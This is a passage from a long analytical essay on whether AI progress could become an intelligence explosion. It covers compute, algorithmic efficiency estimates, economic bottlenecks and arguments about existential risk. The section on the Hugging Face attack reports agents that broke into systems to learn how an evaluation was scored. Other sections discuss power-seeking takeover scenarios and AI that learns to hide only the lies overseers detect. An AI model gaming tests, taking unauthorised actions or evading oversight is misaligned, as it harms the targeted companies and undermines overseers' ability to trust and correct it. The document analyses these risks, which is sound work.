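Even with plenty of compute, each generation of AI takes time to develop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". Progress can head towards infinity at a fixed date, as it does in some economic models, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If developers always need at least a month to train the next model, they can produce at most 12 generations a year.

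That limit could still allow extremely fast growth. Suppose each generation takes exactly one month, and capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would rise about two-millionfold in six months. Ord describes this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, as "important but neglected."

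Strongly diminishing returns could make the loop much less dramatic. An older post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, suggests that designing intelligent machines may be like playing chess, where additional computing power brings ever smaller gains. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it increases roughly as T log T, where T is time. From T = 10 to T = 100, it would rise 20-fold, compared with 10-fold for linear growth. The post's author, who has studied the theory of computation, finds this kind of slowdown very plausible for machine design but says nobody can be sure.

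### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology and to become superhuman at tasks where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. But he doubts that runaway self-improvement will lead to general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

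Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. In a project of ten such tasks where nobody corrected any mistakes, all ten would succeed only 22 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and their July results were about the same as the average for the whole period.

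Estimates based on benchmarks are much higher. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index to get about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 44 times the figure for OpenAI's real research.

He acknowledges that the tasks differ. OpenAI's staff may also give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. More importantly, these figures measure how much research AI can do now, while the argument for a software explosion is about what happens once AI can do all of it. The figures are good reason to expect full automation later than benchmarks suggest, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

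Naam's other arguments address that question more directly. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that further acceleration will take exponentially more compute and money. In a follow-up post, Naam argued that large swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, although METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic. He describes his multiple of 5 to 10 as a reading of the best current data, says he wants better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

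### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related argument based on research spending. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also use an economic model of AI improving itself and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

The trend in cost depends heavily on how progress is measured. The best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, so each 14-point gain takes a training run about 3.5 times as expensive as the last. But Naam also cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that the length of task AI can complete doubles for every five points gained. By that rule, tasks become about seven times as long each year, and the training cost per hour of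 task length falls by half.

Progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find if r is high enough, so diminishing returns make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

Imas does not expect AI to stall. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth of 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of a paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains this kind of delay with "weak links," tasks that people still do slowly and that can hold back the whole economy however quickly machines do the rest. This is the same reasoning as in the production function when σ is below 1.

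*From AI boom to economic bust*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, gives the example of manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies. Doubling their output would therefore increase total output by only 20 percent. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI removes almost all the weak links, but he expects this to take decades.

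These forecasts cover the whole economy, but AI research might have fewer weak links. An AI company could automate its own software work long before anyone automates construction or elder care.

### Chips, electricity and money

The production function assumes a fixed stock of chips. Developers also face limits on how fast they can add to that stock, and these limits matter most for forecasts that assume ever larger training runs.

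Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that the AI industry could initially grow by using capacity that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could switch production to chips designed for AI. Developers also had vast amounts of digital text to train on. The article predicts that some of these advantages will run out. Once chipmakers use up their spare capacity, they need new factories, which take years to build. The article also estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That looks high, because Stanford HAI's figure of 3.3 times a year would give only about a 200-fold increase by mid-2026.

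Electricity could become scarce too. If computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity each year (an illustrative figure), data centres would need about 73 times as much power after five years. The Korea Times warns that their demand could raise energy prices and keep interest rates high, which would make borrowing for new data centres more expensive.

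OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. If that spending grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would reach roughly $250 billion in 2029, which very few companies could pay from their own revenue. A Korea Times article puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, much of it funded by debt, and treats a crash as inevitable. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson writes that AI companies' revenue falls far short of justifying their spending, and mentions fears of a market crash and big cuts to AI development. Neither source shows when investors would stop paying. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute.

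A crash or a chip shortage would make it much harder to keep scaling up training runs, but would do less to prevent a software explosion on existing chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so it could roughly double its compute for research and development if it stopped serving customers, but it would lose nearly all its revenue.

### Missing data

A shortage of training data may also slow AI progress. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that much of the data for automating AI research does not exist. Experienced staff know how to pick promising experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters, but much of this knowledge is unrecorded. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated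 their work, developers would need months of recordings, fail on their first attempt and need more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks many such small delays could add several years to an intelligence explosion.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for training frontier models. Some of these environments teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The company needs expert attackers to design good tasks, but there are few to hire. McIntyre says developers who try to go too fast will "just produce slop."

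Davidson expects companies to solve the problem, partly because people learn from so much less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks that if AI learned many digital skills that efficiently, it could probably pick up others from a few human examples. Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and they can generate more themselves in subjects where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, for example, AI can write many problems and keep only those with verified solutions.

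The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel partly agrees with both sides. He suspects that AI will need huge amounts of expert demonstrations in every field it enters. But he compares AI research to mathematics and, according to Smith, expects algorithmic progress to become "radically faster" once AI matches the best human researchers. These views are compatible if researchers can check new algorithms quickly enough to provide the necessary training data. Reed's objection is strongest for skills whose results take months or years to judge, such as choosing a long-term research direction.

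### What slower progress would change

Even a strong compute bottleneck might leave AI progress uncomfortably fast. At an elasticity of 0.7, software could still improve about five times as fast as today, which would leave much of the pressure on safety testing that worries Chan and colleagues.

AI capabilities can also spread quickly while progress at the frontier is slow. Epoch AI research, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, finds that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Dangerous capabilities that already exist could still become cheap even if the training of larger models slowed. Jones expects AI to transform the economy slowly but still takes seriously the risks of cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons.

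A shortage of compute would not give AI systems better goals either. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without one. On that forecast, researchers would have about 14 years to learn to control such systems, instead of the months or few years a software explosion might allow. If they still couldn't control them by then, the systems could be just as dangerous.

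## The view that neither factor decides the risk

Smith expects AI to look godlike by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion. If so, the pace of progress may matter less than what people do in the meantime. Two groups of writers roughly agree that pace matters less, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. One group thinks AI could permanently disempower humanity whether it improves quickly or slowly, because the danger comes from the goals of AI systems and the pressure to use them. The other thinks a catastrophe is unlikely in either case, because companies, institutions and the physical world limit what even very capable AI can do.

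### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six premises about the years up to 2070. He gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at work that confers great power.

| Premise | Probability | Role of compute, efficiency or speed |
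|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Compute and efficiency help set the date |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Slower progress leaves more time for safety research |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Slower progress leaves more time to act on early warnings |
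| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Less certain if capability rises slowly |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. The estimate is very uncertain. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

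Only the first premise depends directly on compute and efficiency, and Carlsmith drew partly on Cotra's forecast to estimate it. Setting it at 100 percent would raise the total risk from 5 percent to 8 percent, while setting it at 10 percent, perhaps because chip production had collapsed, would lower the total to under 1 percent. But the total covers only the risk by 2070, and much of the risk removed by the lower figure might just come later.

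Carlsmith describes several dramatic ways AI could take off, in which progress is very fast, breaks with past trends, leaves one group far ahead or feeds on itself. He thinks these would make a difference, but he doesn't assume any of them. Humanity could also lose power to many AI systems of similar ability, much as chimpanzees have lost out to humans even though no single human rules the world.

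He expects people to use risky systems because they are useful. In his analogy, scientists engineer chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, confine them to a laboratory and reward them with food for intellectual work. If a pandemic broke out and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, people would find it very hard to refuse their help, even if everyone suspected that the chimps would seize power given the chance. The analogy does not depend on how long the scientists took to breed the chimps.

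### Losing influence without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems don't have to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. American workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces.

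Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, so employers would find it even harder to do without AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that don't depend on their citizens' taxes.

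The obvious remedies could backfire. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Countries that kept people in charge might fall behind those that didn't. Meanwhile, each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked, and GDP could be growing. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would eventually outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs.

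The argument may put too much weight on labour. Many countries support pensioners fairly generously, although most pensioners do no paid work. But pensioners also vote, and they have relatives whose work the state still needs. Nobody has seen a society in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so any historical comparison is loose.

The scenario could happen without a sudden jump, but only if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. Compute and efficiency affect how cheap it becomes. An AI lawyer that cost $500 an hour to run would replace few human lawyers, but at $5 an hour it might replace many. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year. If that continued, the cost would drop from $500 to $5 in less than two years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume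 uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving well short of human ability in most jobs, people would keep much of the economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

### Smith's doubts about the explosion debate

Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that people concerned about safety spend too much time debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen. If AI triggers one once it reaches some level of ability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith thinks governments could slow progress if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could halt it. He also expects an explosion to immediately outpace human alignment research.

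He thinks ordinary progress could be just as dangerous as an explosion. Within about three years, and without anyone calling it an explosion, AI went from struggling to add numbers to solving problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve.

In his preface to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith writes that he worries most about viruses designed by AI. He sees a substantial chance that they will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. A doomsday cult, a suicidal individual or an AI system acting on its own could be responsible, and he suspects that it may not matter much which. A gradual rise in AI capability would be enough for any of them to cause such a catastrophe.

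Smith's case against slowing down is weaker than his case that steady progress is dangerous. He treats a slowdown as only postponing the explosion, but a government could also restrict the feedback loop itself by requiring people to approve each new model before it helps build the next. Even a few extra years could be valuable if people used them well. Smith mentions in the preface that extra time might allow better alignment and tighter security around biology laboratories. He also accepts that slowing down might help alignment research catch up if progress is steady, so pace matters a good deal in his argument if there is no explosion.

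### What the Hugging Face attack shows

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent evidence that AI systems can take serious unauthorised actions without an intelligence explosion. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* says that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that they behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective", according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026). He lists the attack separately from his other main worry, that AI's growing role in building its successors could make progress too fast to control.

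In Carlsmith's terms, the attack was a warning shot, in which a fairly weak system misbehaves and people can still stop it. His fourth premise requires over a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth requires AI to permanently overcome all human resistance. The attack fell far short of both. An AI system that wants to understand a test has a reason to break into a computer, but not obviously a reason to take over the world. A much more capable system might find that more power helped with almost any goal, though the attack can't show whether it would act on this.

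The attack still depended on compute. Years of growth in compute and efficiency made the agents capable enough to carry it out, and running so many at once used inference compute. The Irish Times notes that the incident doesn't show what AI might do when malicious people ask it to cause harm, which is much of what worries Smith.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a normal technology rather than a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will have little effect.

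Their argument starts from how long people take to put inventions to use. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses software to illustrate four stages, which are inventing a method (the language model), turning it into products (the AI code editor), early use (individuals making simple apps) and wider adaptation (eventually, programs tailored closely to each user). More chips can help most directly with the first stage. After that, companies have to build products, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators, and a better model speeds up this work much less.

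The economic evidence so far largely supports people who hold this view. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Smith says that machines smarter than people have arrived, but finds only decent productivity growth and slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago. Narayanan notes in September 2026 that software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over to AI.

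But a technology can become dangerous before it transforms the economy. A terrorist who used AI to make a virus wouldn't need hospitals and law firms to adopt AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, and make a separate argument about safety in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They want governments to build resilience, with many defences spread across society, so that no single failure is disastrous. They consider it brittle to rely on keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, because that depends on a single barrier.

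They don't expect resilience to appear by itself. They warn that governments that fail to invest heavily in it may later be forced into harsher measures that work less well. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends partly on what governments do, and evidence that businesses are slow to adopt AI does little to show that those defences will exist.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of their premises. It denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that strict speed limits would hold back its progress, and that people could safely control AI whose goals they hadn't aligned with their own. *AI is not normal technology* makes a narrower objection. It accepts that the effects may well be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

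Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in an essay on their site's *At a glance* page, that estimates of existential risk from AI are "too unreliable to inform policy". That is a fair criticism of Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate, which varies widely with his inputs. But without a reliable estimate, nobody can be confident that the risk is small.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical for a different reason. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that those who claim self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human haven't supported the growth they assume.

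Neither Good's argument nor Bostrom's formula establishes how quickly one improvement would lead to the next, and Eth and Davidson's estimates of the returns to research are too uncertain to settle the question. Thorstad's complaint that the hypothesis is poorly supported therefore remains strong, although the hypothesis could still be true.

Thorstad's argument gives reason to expect slower progress, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks slow progress is dangerous too. Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a singularity, and Kulveit and colleagues explicitly say theirs doesn't need one. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad argued for concentrating on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. To defend that priority against these arguments, he would need further reasons to think that gradual catastrophes are also unlikely, or that work on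 them now would achieve little.

### Time to correct mistakes

By Carlsmith's own reasoning, pace could matter quite a lot. If slower progress gave people enough time to cut the probability of his fifth premise from 40 percent to 20 percent, his overall risk estimate would fall from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will cause increasingly serious harm that people still manage to contain. Each failure could lead to new laws, product recalls or international agreements. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and societies have largely refrained from cloning humans.

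He gives several reasons why time might not be enough. Developers may fix the behaviour they can see without fixing its cause. For example, if they penalise an AI system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. And some developers might continue despite the danger, for profit or power, which would pressure more careful ones to do the same. Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover also depends on how carelessly people build AI.

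Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior government officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem remains unsolved. Climate change is a better comparison for gradual disempowerment, where the harm is spread out and each step is profitable, than for a sudden attack by AI. Governments may respond differently to an attack, which would be easier to notice and to blame on someone.

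### Whether low risk would last

People who think the risk is modest have to explain why it would stay modest as AI becomes much more capable. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan himself said that the normal-technology framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

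In his September note, Narayanan says he thinks people can stay in charge without checking every task, provided that the process as a whole has enough points where they can oversee it. If AI ran the whole cycle of building its successors, those points could disappear and people could lose control. He would rather regulate that closed loop than set thresholds for compute. So although he expects even complete automation of individual research tasks to change little, he doesn't claim that the risk would be low regardless of speed.

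Kulveit and colleagues would say that people could lose those points of oversight even without a closed loop, because a company that removes a slow human check gains an advantage and its competitors then have to do the same. Narayanan's evidence counts against this for now, since software companies have kept their engineers. But they have kept them partly because AI can't yet do the work that is hard to specify. If AI learned to do that work better than people, engineers could no longer rely on being useful to keep their jobs, and someone would have to protect human oversight deliberately.

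In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply to a related worry by saying that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. They favour resilience partly because it lets society adapt to dangers that nobody foresaw. Resilience could also grow as AI improves, since defenders would have better tools too. This would only work if institutions strengthened their defences about as fast as new dangers appeared, which would be much easier if AI improved slowly.

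## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Alexander and Crox both updated old forecasts by assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That figure comes from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2 to 16 times, and some researchers doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the contributions of algorithms and compute.

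### How researchers measure efficiency

Most estimates come from records of published models. For each model, researchers collect its training compute, its release date and some measure of its capability, and then fit an equation to all of them. In its simplest form, the equation is:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × years

Here a sets the starting level, b is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and c is how many points a year of better methods adds at fixed compute. A developer who waits a year can reach the same capability with less compute, so efficiency grows by a factor of 10^(c/b) each year.

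Suppose we estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points (b = 10) and a year of better methods adds 5 (c = 5). Efficiency then appears to grow by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year. If a tenfold increase in compute really adds only 5 points, efficiency grows by a factor of 10 each year. Overestimating the effect of compute can therefore lead us to underestimate algorithmic progress.

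Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a more elaborate equation to over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by how well each model predicted text from two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a given level halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

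The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Its first author, Anson Ho, calls this clearly false in his Epoch AI newsletter essay. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the study's equation overstates compute's contribution. It understates that contribution if small models attract attention only when they are unusually well made. Ho accepts a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill that algorithmic efficiency could have grown as much as nine times more slowly than the study estimated.

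Researchers can also pick one level of capability, find the models that reached it over time, and measure how fast the compute they used fell. This needs fewer assumptions, but usually only a handful of models are suitable, so the estimate can be far off. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an implausible efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million, times a year.

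### Estimates from 3 to 16 times a year

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. To find out how much compute helps when methods stay the same, they first used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because each family comes in several sizes that its developer trained in nearly the same way.

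Time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Combining this relationship with a model of AI research gives an estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores instead of measured.

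In December 2025, Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI again estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency was improving, and got about 6-fold a year. Other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tracked how fast the compute needed for fixed levels of capability fell, and got a median of 16-fold a year. In Ho's 2026 essay, his best guess is 10-fold.

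| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, recalculated with newer data | Text prediction, pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | Length of software tasks, mostly pretraining |
| Ho and others, December 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Catching up with earlier models, mostly pretraining |
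| Ho, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |

These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the techniques developers have since learned to apply after that stage. Ho tries to include the later stages in his guess of 10, but he relies on judgement because developers publish too little about the compute they use there.

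Scher's figure describes catch-up progress, meaning how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing capability. It is therefore a better guide to how soon others will copy a capability than to when a new one will arrive.

Benchmarks could also exaggerate progress, because developers can train models to do well on a test without making them much more useful. Ho thinks this is a reason to doubt fast estimates slightly more. As a rough check, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the difference implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

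### What each rate implies

If compute grows fourfold each year, each efficiency rate gives a different division of the credit on a logarithmic scale.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from efficiency | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 23% | 77% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 44% | 56% |
| 10 times | 40 times | 62% | 38% |
| 60 times | 240 times | 75% | 25% |

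The recalculated range for the 2024 study alone covers this entire table, so people can cite Ho for a rate of 3 if they believe compute drove most of the progress, or for a rate of 10 if they believe algorithms did. Uncertainty about compute growth matters much less. If compute grew fivefold each year instead of fourfold, a threefold efficiency gain would account for 41 percent of progress instead of 44 percent.

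Like the formula for effective compute, these shares take for granted that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training their own models. They began with a small, modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In experiments called ablations, they replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

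Most of the improvements were small. A newer activation function, which shapes signals inside the network, raised efficiency by 17 percent. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text raised it by 44 percent. Moving a step that keeps signals in a stable range raised it by 87 percent, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning speed raised it by less than 5 percent. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that the gains reported in papers introducing an improvement were usually larger than those reported in later papers.

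The improvements also overlapped. When the team undid four of them at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, though multiplying their separate effects had predicted a factor of about 3.5. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of many separate improvements will therefore overestimate the total.

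Together, the improvements tested in these experiments produced a gain of less than 10 times. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other papers that the improvements they had not tested contributed a further factor of less than 10, for a total under 100. The 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.5 times a year, a little below the usual threefold figure. Most of the difference must come from something that barely shows up in small models.

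### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of increasing size alongside LSTMs, the leading type of network before researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. An LSTM needed 6 times as much compute to match a Transformer at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

For each type of network, they fitted the relation between compute (C) and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

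loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never completely predictable. A is a constant for each type. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, and it was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's advantage changes with its compute:

LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.39

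Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. A 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, very close to the modern Transformer's, so the many changes to Transformers since then have hardly affected how well they scale.

A second improvement also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed by nearly a factor of 10 at the largest scale they consider.

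Their estimate of the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is 6,930 times in one version of the paper and 3,360 times in a later one, both a little over 2 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for almost nine-tenths of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times a year for frontier runs. If compute grows fourfold each year, efficiency accounts for 23 percent of progress at the lower rate and 40 percent at the higher one.

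The experiments are good evidence that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do, but the estimates of the total gain are much less certain. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to about 10²³, which is thousands of times smaller than the largest known training runs. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to about 36,000 times. The yearly rate varied less, from 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues also note that LSTMs might scale better than the experiments showed, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have put little work into scaling LSTMs.

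The switch to Transformers cannot explain the highest recent estimates either, because GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b and the other leading language models of the past few years are all Transformers. If efficiency among them has really grown tenfold a year, the gains must have come from other changes.

### Whether small experiments reveal large gains

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes a similar study by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago. The team asked whether researchers could have recognised past advances without much compute. They called an advance compute-independent if it already helps small models, and compute-dependent if it gives them little benefit or makes them worse.

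The team added several advances to a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three of them, all compute-independent, together raised efficiency by about 3.5 times. Josephson classes the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimates that it raised efficiency by 10 to 50 times at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99 percent of past efficiency gains, and concludes that companies with large amounts of compute have a big advantage in research because they can test ideas that look useless at small scale.

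Gundlach and colleagues also found that most of the benefit appeared at scale, but the two studies disagree about the most important example, the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute. A small team could easily have noticed a gain of that size, although it would have greatly underestimated the gain at larger scales.

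Gundlach and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because they compared the two networks at many sizes, while Josephson's team tested advances at one size and relied on published papers to judge how they would behave at others. So scale-dependent methods are not necessarily hard to discover with little compute, though some are. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unimportant when researchers introduced it in 2019 but became valuable as models grew.

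### Why the credit has no clean division

When an algorithm's advantage depends on scale, the credit for progress can be divided between compute and algorithms in more than one way. If a developer moves from an LSTM trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained on 3 × 10¹⁶, compute grows 30 times. An LSTM would need 26 times the Transformer's compute to match its result, so effective compute grows 30 × 26 = 780 times.

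The algorithm's share of the progress depends on whether the developer changes the algorithm or buys the compute first, even though the total progress is the same. If the developer buys the compute first, the algorithm contributes a factor of 26, or 49 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If the developer changes the algorithm first, it contributes a factor of 6.3, or 28 percent, and the extra compute is credited with the rest. The difference, 21 percent of the total progress, requires both the new algorithm and the extra compute, and there is no good reason to credit it to only one of them.

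Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. The developer invents nothing new, but the models' efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

Compute also helps to produce new algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so if compute growth halves, efficiency growth eventually halves too. If this is right, an estimate that algorithms produced 44 percent of progress does not show how much progress would have happened without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is disputable, because it leaves no role for researchers' labour and rules out a software explosion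 from the start.

Some algorithms mainly let developers use more compute. Methods of splitting a model across thousands of chips may not reduce the number of operations, but no developer could do a training run as large as Grok 4's without them. Someone dividing AI progress between compute and algorithms would count the extra operations as growth in compute and give these methods no credit.

### What Forethought concludes from scale dependence

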